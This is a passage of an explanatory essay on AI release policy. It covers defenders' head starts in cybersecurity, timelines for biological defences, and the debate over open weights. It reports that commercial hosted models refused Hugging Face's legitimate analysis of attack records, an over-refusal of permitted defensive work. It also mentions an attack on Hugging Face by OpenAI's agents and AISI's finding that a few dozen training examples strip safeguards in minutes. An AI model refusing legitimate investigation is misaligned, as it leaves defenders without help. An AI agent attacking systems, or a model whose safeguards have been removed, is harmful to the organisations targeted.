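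Defenders don't have to fix everything at once. Of roughly 95,000 flaws that received an official identifier in 2026, only about 200 had appeared by November on the US government's list of those known to be exploited. The list misses attacks that go unnoticed, and criminals may exploit many more flaws as hacking gets easier, but defenders still have fewer urgent repairs to make than the number of findings suggests. A short head start could help them more if they used it for a few well-chosen repairs than for thousands of unsorted reports.

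### Defenders without security teams

Glasswing's first partners were among the organisations best able to use an advanced model. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) worry more about hospitals, water companies and port authorities, which run essential services with old equipment and few security staff. In Commey's formula, these organisations have a low m, and access to a model does little to raise it.

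Ee and Kraprayoon, who in 2025 proposed a scheme much like Glasswing, want governments to run a programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid-19 vaccines quickly. Governments would first decide which defenders matter most, such as energy and water suppliers and the makers of software that many others depend on. They would then pay for tools suited to those organisations and tested on digital copies of their systems, and send engineers to install them. An American health research agency is already spending over $40 million on automatic patching tools for hospitals.

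They also warn against wasting a delay. China kept Covid-19 largely under control for two years, but its vaccines were less potent than the best Western ones and too few elderly people took them. When it lifted its restrictions, a wave of deaths followed.

### Biological defences take longer

A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day. A vaccine takes far more work, because developers must design it, test it on volunteers and manufacture it, and health workers must then give it to people one at a time. Most vaccines have taken many years. The first Covid-19 vaccines approved in Western countries took only about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome, but they relied on years of earlier research.

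Suppose a biological defence takes five years on average (m = 0.2) and attackers gain the dangerous ability after 5.5 months on average. A one-year head start then gives defenders an 8% chance of finishing first. If attackers also needed five years on average and the head start lasted five years, the chance would rise to 43%. The five-year average for defences is an assumption, and some measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, could take effect sooner. Still, a delay of a few months would rarely be long enough to build a new biological defence.

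Withholding a model may nonetheless be a better policy in biology than in cybersecurity. A hacking model finds the same flaws for defenders as for attackers, so defenders lose a great deal without it. A model that explains how to grow a virus helps a vaccine developer much less, because the developer already has trained staff and still has to run the trials. The possible loss is also larger, because a pandemic can't be undone the way a company can restore its files after an attack. In Commey's model, severe misuse, low defensive value and irreversible losses all favour control. The benefit would come mainly from keeping dangerous help away from people for as long as possible, and less from what defenders could finish in the meantime.

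### The argument over open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that restricting them would take tools away from the defenders who most need help. Their best example comes from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attackers' actions with commercial hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on its own hardware, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company.

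One incident cannot show how often safeguards obstruct defenders, and Hugging Face has an interest in the success of open models because its website distributes them. But the problem is plausible, since an investigator's request may contain the same material that filters are built to detect. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep an approved model of their own in reserve, and did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. Commey adds that a developer could supply such a model privately, or offer identified investigators an emergency mode with fewer filters. Either option would meet the need without publishing the weights.

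*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues more broadly that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, users may turn to unapproved services that nobody monitors. It cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and that 30 of them offer AI chips. Elsewhere, people must send their data abroad or run an open model themselves. This is a good reason to subsidise access for poorer countries, but it does not show that their defenders need the newest and most dangerous capabilities on the day they appear. Open weights don't reach everyone either. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital is likely to have.

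Those who favour restriction reply that publication is permanent. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) therefore argue in *Beyond the Binary* that openness should depend on evidence that a particular model is safe to release. The ease of removing safeguards also weakens the case for safeguarded open weights, the most successful policy in Commey's simulations. The simulations assume that sophisticated attackers will remove the safeguards but that many opportunistic ones will not. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards within minutes. One skilled person could do this and share the altered model for unskilled attackers to download. Safeguarded open weights would then protect people little better than minimally restricted ones, the policy that won least often in the simulations.

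Developers' preferences are a poor guide to policy. A company that sells access to a closed model earns money from restriction whether or not defenders use the time well. Publishing weights may help a company win customers or weaken a competitor while other people are harmed by misuse. Commey therefore recommends tying the end of a head start to results, such as tested patches for the most important software and help for organisations that could not install them alone. A fixed date would let a developer end the restriction before most repairs were in place, or prolong it after progress on repairs had stopped.
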